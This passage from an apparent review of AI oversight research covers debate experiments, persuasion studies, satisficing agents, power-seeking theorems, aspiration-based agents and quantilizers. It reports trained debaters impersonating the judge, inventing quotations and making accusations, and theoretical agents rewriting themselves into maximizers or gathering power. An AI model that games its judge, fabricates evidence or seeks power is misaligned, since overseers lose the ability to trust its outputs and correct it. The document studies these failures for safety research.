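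If each of these assumptions fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument, the prover's answers at equilibrium are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. For 90% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, each assumption can fail on only about five questions in a million. Real questions are unlikely to meet such a strict condition, so the theorem is better evidence that obfuscation can be avoided in principle than that a trained system would avoid it. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

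In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this way on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. They blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn. But their prover barely changed from its starting policy, and they list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations. Because the small models couldn't play the game, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they could.

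### Does debate help a judge decide?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and may take questions from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results in earlier work. Short debates about reading passages didn't help judges in 2022. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 favored debate when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

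The comparison with consultancy can also overstate debate's advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the advisers in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser who is allowed to choose which answer to defend is a more realistic baseline and is harder for debate to beat.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used advisers of this kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In debate, but not in consultancy, a second copy of the model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 score from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

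| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. The prompt also matters, since a simpler one halved the gain for the first pairing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer can test whether the critic recognizes wrong solutions better than the judge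 does and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which training would otherwise reinforce. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique produced most of the benefit, which suggests that an informed objection helped the judge more than a long exchange did.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life." One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

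The rise in the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started below chance and so had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be luck. Judges who were right 58% of the time on a choice between two statements would also provide a very noisy training signal. When several people voted with different weights, accuracy reached 65.3%.

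Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Unlike the human judges, who knew little about the topics, these two models were already right most of the time, so the debaters had less to teach them and more chances to mislead them.

### Training debaters to win

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, so whether it produces better answers after many rounds of optimization matters more than whether it helps a judge once. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the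 AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so the team trained a better-calibrated judge for the 2024 experiment.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a low-compute stand-in for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker judge scored them. On programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered the share of correct solutions, as in other cases of overoptimization. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, the decline disappeared. Optimizing the critic by selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference. Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped with programming and visual puzzles but hurt with formal mathematical proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

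In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems. The model acted as Alice, who wrote a solution, and as Bob, who criticized it. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

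| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Reward comes from the true answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small. The larger difference came later, when accuracy without Bob fell while the judge's approval kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of Alice's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or made similar comments about the verdict. With Bob in the game, this behavior didn't appear and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable for tasks with no answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

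Part of this stability may come from weaker optimization pressure on the solutions at each step. The debate runs used a learning rate one quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice, which could delay the decline. Weaker pressure is a less plausible explanation for the higher peak, because training without Bob also peaked before getting worse.

Kenton and colleagues also tried an ordinary contest, in which the judge saw two of Alice's solutions together and gave its preference. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Adding a critic of a single solution did reduce the problem in this experiment.

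### Persuasion with and without an opponent

A debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, whether or not its answer is right, and AI systems have become very good at convincing people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

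This is strong evidence against relying on a judge's approval when a capable system argues alone. It is weaker evidence against debate, because an equally capable opponent answers every argument. But if both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount, the verdict still depends on which side the judge finds easier to believe, so debate works only if that tends to be the correct side.

Some results suggest that it is. Arnesen and colleagues found gains from training with an opponent but not from training without one. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue better for positions they already favor. But that study used an AI judge and couldn't measure whether the judge's verdicts were accurate, and a model's favored position may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers at the start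 of some runs. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice ended up solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the same reward still taught Bob to attack nearly everything. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance between the players but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although Alice used the replies partly to write in capital letters and make accusations. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

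In another, more direct test of the advantage of truth, they gave Bob the correct verdicts during training and rewarded it for convincing the judge of them. Bob learned this only slowly, though in a separate run it readily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. So a debater can know the truth and still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it.

An opponent therefore helps most when it can turn a dispute into something the judge can check. In the sweater example, a critic could point out that step six of the winning guide uses chlorine bleach, and the judge could read the warning on the bottle. Math problems also allow such a check. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have much more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, where no such check exists.

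## Agents that stop at good enough

A debater trained to win keeps looking for a more convincing argument even after finding a sufficient one. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold. Herbert Simon used the term for people and firms, and researchers have since applied it to several formal agents that behave quite differently. Some of them search as hard as a maximizer, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected score.

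### Four agents with one name

The differences appear when outcomes are uncertain. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, and a plan's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the plan makes each outcome. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility per paperclip, nine paperclips are enough, and it must choose among three plans.

| Plan | Result | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most nine |
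|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine once | Ten with probability 90%, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| Run the machine and clear any jams | Ten with probability 99%, otherwise none | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Take over every factory nearby | A million with probability 99.9%, otherwise none | 999,000 | 8.991 |

- A threshold satisficer accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least nine. All three plans pass.
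- A capped maximizer gets no utility from a tenth paperclip, and it maximizes the expected value of this bounded utility. It takes over the factories, because that plan is the likeliest to deliver nine paperclips.
- A cost-limited searcher looks at plans one at a time and stops when another look would cost more than it is likely to gain. Its choice depends on the order of the plans and the cost of looking.
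- A target-seeking agent wants the expected utility to equal nine, or to fall within a narrow range around nine. Only running the machine once qualifies.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) also uses a target of nine. His threshold satisficer is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips. A capped maximizer would keep counting them, since each recount makes it slightly more certain. Capping a utility function removes the reward for producing more but not the reward for certainty, so an agent could use almost unlimited resources to raise its certainty from 99.9% to 99.9999%.

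The cap does protect against long shots. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected value is ten paperclips, so a threshold satisficer may accept it, even though the gamble will almost certainly produce nothing. A capped maximizer would value it at practically zero.

### When the threshold comes from the cost of searching

The cost-limited searcher follows a rule that is easy to work out. Suppose an agent generates drafts whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each draft costs 0.02. If the best score so far is t, the next draft beats it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more draft is therefore

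(1 − t) · (1 − t)/2 = (1 − t)²/2.

The agent should stop when this gain equals the cost. Setting (1 − t)²/2 = 0.02 gives (1 − t)² = 0.04, so the threshold is t = 0.8. With a lower threshold, the agent would sometimes stop when another draft was still worth generating, and with a higher one it would sometimes continue when another draft was not.

| Threshold | Average number of drafts | Average cost | Average accepted score | Score minus cost |
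|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

This agent stops early because each draft takes a lot of effort to produce, and it relies entirely on the score. If a draft took a hundredth of the effort, the same calculation would raise the threshold to 0.98. Now suppose the score is faulty and every draft above 0.95 is worthless. A quarter of the drafts accepted at a threshold of 0.8 would be worthless, compared with all of those accepted at 0.98. Faster hardware or a more capable model therefore weakens whatever protection the effort of searching provided, just when protection matters more. The main stopping algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues works on the same principle.

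Economists call such a threshold a reservation price. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes 41 programs that computer science students wrote for a shopping problem in which the best strategy was a fixed reservation price of about 789. Some students were told to maximize and others to copy their own habits, but there was no significant difference between the two groups.

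A threshold meant to guard against an unreliable score has to come from something other than that score. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how people adjust their aspiration levels from one period to the next. In a passage that *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* quotes, he admits that the theory leaves open where the first level comes from. The designer of a software agent can set that level, but keeping it below the scores that mislead requires knowing roughly where those scores begin, which takes a sample of outputs with known true rewards. Letting the agent adjust its own level, as Simon's decision makers do, could be worse, because a very capable agent finds good options easily and would keep raising its threshold.

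### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

The title of Armstrong's post states his main objection to threshold satisficers. He compares two worlds, one containing an agent that maximizes U and the other an agent that satisfices for U:

E(U, given a maximizer) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer).

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as a satisficer, which sometimes makes a different one. If a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that meets its target, it could therefore also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This may be easier for an agent that can rewrite its own code.

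The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it wants to. In the paperclip example, running the machine once already meets the threshold, which gives the agent no reason to rewrite itself rather than press the start button. Several commenters made this point. But an agent with no objection to becoming a maximizer is still a poor basis for safety, because the outcome depends on which good-enough option it happens to find first.

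Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show where she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected winnings before the toss are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. Even if she would refuse the nine half of the time, she could expect only 8.75. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one.

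Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she judges each move separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would choose "refuse the nine" and meet her target without changing her code. She would act like a maximizer in this game, but she could still use her original way of choosing in games where several strategies meet her target.

A satisficer can also stay as it is and build a maximizer to do the work. A commenter pointed out that building a helper that gathers resources without limit is often a simple way to reach a modest goal, and that the helper may keep going after the goal has been met. A rule against this is hard to code because it has to cover every sufficiently dangerous machine, including self-copying machines that don't maximize anything.

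One proposed repair is to require that expected utility never fall below the threshold again. The flaw, according to the discussion under the post, is that new information could lower the agent's estimate after it passes the threshold, so the agent could satisfy the requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off.

Armstrong's other objection is that a threshold leaves the agent's behavior undefined. A satisficer nearly always has many options that meet the threshold and no rule for choosing among them, whereas a maximizer rarely faces an exact tie. In one of his examples, an agent only has to press a button that makes a single paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese, as long as the button gets pressed. An agent can meet the threshold without doing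 the minimum, so a designer who wants low effort or low impact has to specify it separately.

### Refusing a free improvement

Sally's original plan, to accept nine paperclips when she could just as easily have ten, faces a standard objection to satisficing in ethics. Suppose a doctor can press one of two buttons with equal effort. The first cures 90 patients, and the second cures the same 90 and ten more. Satisficing permits a doctor who regards 90 cures as enough to press the first. People often have good reasons to settle for less, such as saving effort or keeping a promise, but this doctor has none, and telling the other ten patients that 90 cures were enough seems a poor justification.

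The best reply for AI systems is that an agent compares answers by their scores, and an answer with a higher score may not be better. In the sweater example, moving from answer E to answer F raises the proxy reward from 7.4 to 9.6 with no extra effort, but it destroys the sweater. An agent that raised its score whenever doing so took no extra effort would end up at the top of the ranking, which makes it a maximizer. A designer who distrusts the top of the ranking therefore has to let the agent pass up some apparent improvements, and some of those will be real.

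This reply works only to the extent that the distrust is justified. If the score is a reliable count of cured patients, the ethicists are right and the threshold leaves ten people uncured. The reply also doesn't justify choosing at random among passing options when the designer has trustworthy information about which is better.

### An agent with a ceiling as well as a floor

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described agents to which his own argument does not apply. The paper explains that a threshold satisficer accepts any choice whose expected utility is above its threshold and rejects any choice below it. Raising expected utility can make an unacceptable choice acceptable but never the reverse, so a maximizer's choice is acceptable whenever any choice is. If the agent also has an upper limit, raising expected utility can make an acceptable choice unacceptable,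 and becoming a maximizer may break the agent's rule.

Suppose three actions have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action will become unavailable at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. A maximizer would average (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. Any other fixed ranking of the three actions also misses the range, with an average of about 1.7, 3.3 or 6.7. But an agent with circular preferences, which picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, averages 5, which is within the range. Tossing a coin each time also averages 5.

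An agent can stop at good enough only if its target is below the best it could achieve. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, an agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks one as its utility. If it aims for an average of 1/2, it can choose blindly. If it aims for 2/3, it has to take the larger number every time, because 2/3 is the highest average possible.

An agent of this kind that tries to keep its estimate within a range may refuse to watch a video that would settle the question, because the answer would push the estimate to one end. It may also rewrite itself into something other than a maximizer. If the three utilities are 0, 4 and 11 and chance removes the 11, the agent can get at most 4, so it has a reason to commit to a different rule beforehand.

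A more serious weakness is that a ceiling on the average still allows extreme actions if their probability is small enough. In the paperclip example, a target-seeking agent can get an expected nine paperclips by taking over the factories with a probability of about 1 in 111,000 and otherwise doing nothing. It could carry out a less extreme plan with a much higher probability. Armstrong regards mixing an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one as this design's failure mode, and concludes in the discussion that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. His examples show that not every non-maximizer turns into a maximizer, but they don't provide a safe agent.

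### Counting the ways to pass

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself may favor plans that keep its options open, simply because there are more such plans. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In their first example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple.

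The theorem starts with any utility function, such as 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, and covers all six ways of assigning those three numbers to the three outcomes. It compares the number of assignments that make survival more likely than death with the number that make death more likely. "Most" means that, for every starting utility function, the first count is at least n times the second. Here n is 2, because survival offers two outcomes for every one that death offers. Assignments that make survival and death equally likely are left out of both counts.

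A satisficer in this model chooses with equal probability among all outcomes that reach its threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 5 and 10 qualify.

| Utility of death | Number of arrangements | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |
| 5 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
| 10 | 2 | Never | Half the time |

The maximizer favors survival in four arrangements and death in two. The satisficer favors survival in two, favors death in none and is evenly split in the other four, so both meet the definition. Averaged over all six arrangements, each survives two thirds of the time, as would an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random.

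The proof depends on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. If a satisficer chooses death with some probability, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry with the same probability. Each assignment of utilities that favors death can therefore be matched with one that favors the cherry and another that favors the apple. Any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities has this property, whether it maximizes, minimizes, accepts everything above a threshold or targets an exact value. The theorem also covers best-of-N when the draws are uniform.

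Having more options isn't enough; the larger set must contain copies of the smaller one, meaning that relabeling outcomes turns the options in one into options in the other. Suppose one action leads to outcome X for certain, while two others are gambles between Y and Z, one at 30–70 and the other at 70–30. Neither gamble is a copy of the certain option. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the certain option is best in four of the six ways to assign them to X, Y and Z, even though there are two gambles.

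Capability matters too. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and so more subject to the theorem. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms had no effect on where it went. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from another room when swords are worth more than keys.

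The result shows that a modest threshold isn't enough to remove a satisficer's tendency to keep its options open. If a thousand passing plans involve gathering resources and one involves shutting down, a satisficer that chooses among them at random will shut down about once in a thousand times. But the model assumes that the agent chooses at random from all the passing plans. Simon's decision maker instead takes the first acceptable option he comes across. If an agent tries familiar plans first, its choice depends on more than expected utilities, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though it may still be unsafe.

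### Does the count predict anything?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such theorems support the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity. He focuses on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents, but he expects many of his remarks to apply to its extensions, including the 2022 result.

He first objects that the theorem doesn't establish what the fear requires. It shows that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. "Power" here means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save whales or drink green tea. The fear requires the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people.

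He then proposes a trick called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting argument most agents should choose to go there. If they would, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent sees all the sheep as much alike, then counting states was already a poor guide to what agents choose.

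Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its utilities. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Most rearrangements of those numbers give a crime the highest value. That doesn't mean the person is decent by luck, because upbringing doesn't shape values by shuffling them, and neither does the training of an AI system.

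The last two objections are strong reasons not to read "most" as a probability. The count depends on how the modeler divides the world into states, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. But the person in Thorstad's example is decent because of a good upbringing, and it is an open question whether training does as well for an AI system. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that the results are no cause for concern if the AI is aligned with human interests.

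Doubts about whether the count is a good guide to trained agents apply equally to maximizers and satisficers, so they don't show that a threshold makes an agent safe. If the count is a good guide, it applies to satisficers too. Either way, safety has to come from what the agent values or from how it chooses among the options that meet the threshold.

### Passing a target from step to step

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues have studied how an agent should choose among acceptable options. Their project, SatisfIA, starts from the premise that a highly capable agent must not maximize any function of the state of the world. Instead, they give the agent a target, called an aspiration. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. The quantity can be anything measurable, such as apples bought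 or the global mean temperature, and more of it need not be better.

Most tasks take several steps, so the agent needs a way to turn a target for the whole task into a target for each step. Their post *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives a procedure:

1. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after taking that action.
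2. It gives each action a target, which is the current target if that lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit if it doesn't.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
4. After acting, it checks how far up the action's range the target was, and sets its next target equally far up the range that is now available.

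In the post's example, a household robot wants an expected 2.5 apples. It can stay home and get none, walk to the market, or take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Its expected total can be anywhere from 3 to 6 apples if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes the bus.

If the robot considers walking and staying at home, their targets are 3 and 0 apples. It walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, so it averages 2.5. If it considers the bus, the range is 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, which the robot averages by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it gets to the market two thirds of the time, the overall average is again 2.5.

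The post proves that this always works if the target is achievable at the start, the agent's model predicts the effects of its actions correctly, and the task has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

Simpler ways of passing a target from one step to the next can miss the intended total. Suppose an agent can stay at home or go to a shop and buy up to 20 apples. Its designer wants it to get ten, half the maximum, and tells it to aim halfway between the worst and best available results at every step. In the shop, it buys ten apples on average. At home, it therefore chooses between getting zero and an average of ten, so it aims for five. It goes to the shop half the time and averages five apples instead of ten.

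Subtracting what the agent already has from the target can also fail. Suppose the target is ten apples, and the first stop yields either 15 or one with equal probability. If the agent gets 15, it can't buy minus five more, so it ends with 15. If it gets one, it buys nine more and ends with ten, so the average is 12.5. If the second stop offers up to nine apples, the procedure above corrects this by having the agent buy only four after getting one, because 15 and five average ten.

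This correction also shows that the guarantee holds only on average. After a bad start, the agent could still get exactly ten apples, but it deliberately settles for five to offset a lucky outcome that never happened. A household that shops every week may not mind, because the differences average out, but they can't in a task that happens only once. In the post's more alarming example, an agent that has to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. This is Armstrong's mixture of extremes again. The expectation alone doesn't rule it out, so Heitzig and colleagues do so through the choice of actions in step 3.

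### Using the leftover freedom

Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, maximizes a quantity, while a great many achieve a moderate target. SatisfIA treats this wide choice of policies as the main benefit of its design. The policies that hit an exact value form a set with just one dimension fewer than the set of all policies, and widening the target to an interval usually restores that dimension. The designer can then look for safe policies within this large set.

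In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. A buyer might ask for ten pieces of fruit in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The acceptable combinations form a region, and the algorithm keeps the expected totals inside it. The quantities can also be probabilities of events, so a designer could ask for at least a 95% chance of finishing a task and at most a 0.1% chance of a specified accident. The guarantee still depends on a correct model of the world.

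The paper suggests several criteria for choosing among the actions that remain. One is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Another is to avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, by malfunction or by choice. Dima and colleagues warn against optimizing these criteria fully, since they are imperfect measures too. They would have the agent choose at random, with odds that favor the safer actions, on the grounds that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't cover an agent that uses these criteria, because its choices depend on what an action is or where it leads as well as on the action's expected utility.

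If the region has no upper limit, the agent starts as a threshold satisficer. But when there is only one quantity, the procedure can narrow the range of acceptable totals as the task goes on, and later ranges may end below the maximum. The agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

The design has three weaknesses that more careful arithmetic won't remove. The first is that it still relies on a measurement, which can be wrong. An agent that has to bring home ten apples could bring ten apple-shaped candles instead if a faulty counter registered them as apples. A moderate target can at least be met honestly, so the agent has less need to exploit the fault. If the target is higher than any honest plan can reach, only exploits will pass, as happened when a threshold of 8 left only the bleach answer on the list.

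Learning is also harder for an agent that aims at a number. It needs accurate estimates of the totals, whereas a maximizer's estimates can be far off as long as they rank the best action first. In early experiments that Heitzig supervised, agents that learned to aim at a number showed promise in simple tasks with a few levers to choose from but did much worse in small grid worlds, apparently because their estimates were too low.

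The last weakness is that SatisfIA's design excludes most of today's language models. It assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's learned model of the world, so that they can prove how it behaves. Developers build most language models as a single large neural network that learns its own way of choosing.

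## Quantilizers: sampling from the better part of ordinary behavior

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks those actions by expected proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Developers don't write a language model's decision procedure by hand, but they can draw answers from the model and score them, and a quantilizer needs little more than that.

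In *New paper*, its announcement of the paper, MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates. Spreading some other fatal disease would achieve this. But hardly anyone would do that, so the plan makes up a tiny share of the base policy. A maximizer would choose it if it scored highest, but a quantilizer would rarely choose it, however high it scored.

### Drawing from the top fraction

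If π₀(a) is the probability of action a under the base policy, the quantilizer's probability is

π(a) = π₀(a) / q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for actions below it.

An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. In the sweater example with q = 0.25, answers F and G each go from 10% to 40%, and E gets the remaining 20%.

| q | Answers in the draw | Chance of bleach | Average true reward |
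|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 10% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | F, G, E, C, J | 20% | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | F, G, E | 33% | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | F, G | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | F | 100% | 0 |

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base policy might take.

### The limit on hidden harm

Let c(a) be the hidden harm of an action, meaning harm that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer never gives an action more than π₀(a)/q, so its expected hidden harm satisfies

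Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a).

The last sum is the base policy's expected harm, so quantilizing multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. If the base policy ruins one sweater per thousand answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 ruins at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 sweaters per answer, or one in ten. It reaches that limit only if every harmful answer is in the top 1%. If harmful answers are equally common at every level of the ranking, it still ruins one in a thousand, and if they all rank below the top 1%, it ruins none. The developer can rely on the limit without knowing which case applies.

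A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. Another policy with the same divergence could choose an action 38% of the time even if the base policy chooses it only once in a million times. The quantilizer would choose that action at most once in ten thousand times.

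A smaller q raises both the proxy reward and the possible harm. Suppose the base policy's proxy rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its expected hidden harm is 0.001 on the same scale. The top fraction q has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer guarantees an expected true reward of at least 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q.

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed true reward |
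|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The best q here is √(2 × 0.001), or about 0.045. It depends on the base policy's harm, which a developer can only estimate. If the true harm is 0.01 instead of 0.001, a q of 0.045 guarantees only 0.75, while the best q, 0.14, guarantees 0.86.

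### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy that keeps expected hidden harm to at most 1/q times the base policy's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful.

If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behavior, all the harm might lie in that action, and the policy would exceed the limit. Every policy that meets the condition must therefore keep this ratio at or below 1/q for every action. A policy collects the most proxy reward under this cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

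The theorem assumes that the proxy reward can leave out harms but not benefits, and that the designer knows the base policy's average harm but not which actions cause it. A designer who knows that bleach dissolves wool can delete answer F and do better than any quantilizer.

The same assumption explains why a quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking. *Quantilization*, a page that collects work on the subject from the web forum LessWrong, lists a 2023 question by Alex Altair about why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end. In the sweater example, dropping F and drawing from the next four answers would raise the average true reward from 6.0 to 7.5. But if the harm could be anywhere in the ranking, cutting off the top only makes the guarantee worse. Drawing from 40% of the base policy instead of 50% raises the cap from 2 to 2.5, and the answers score lower on average. Cutting off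 the top makes sense when a developer has evidence that errors grow quickly there, as the experiments on overoptimization often found.

### An acceptance threshold is a choice of q

Suppose a developer draws answers from an unchanged base policy and sends the first one that reaches an acceptance threshold. Let s be the base pass rate, the probability that a single draft passes. A passing answer y can be the first draft, or the second after one failure, or the third after two, and so on. The probability of sending it is therefore

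π₀(y) + (1 − s) · π₀(y) + (1 − s)² · π₀(y) + … = π₀(y) / s.

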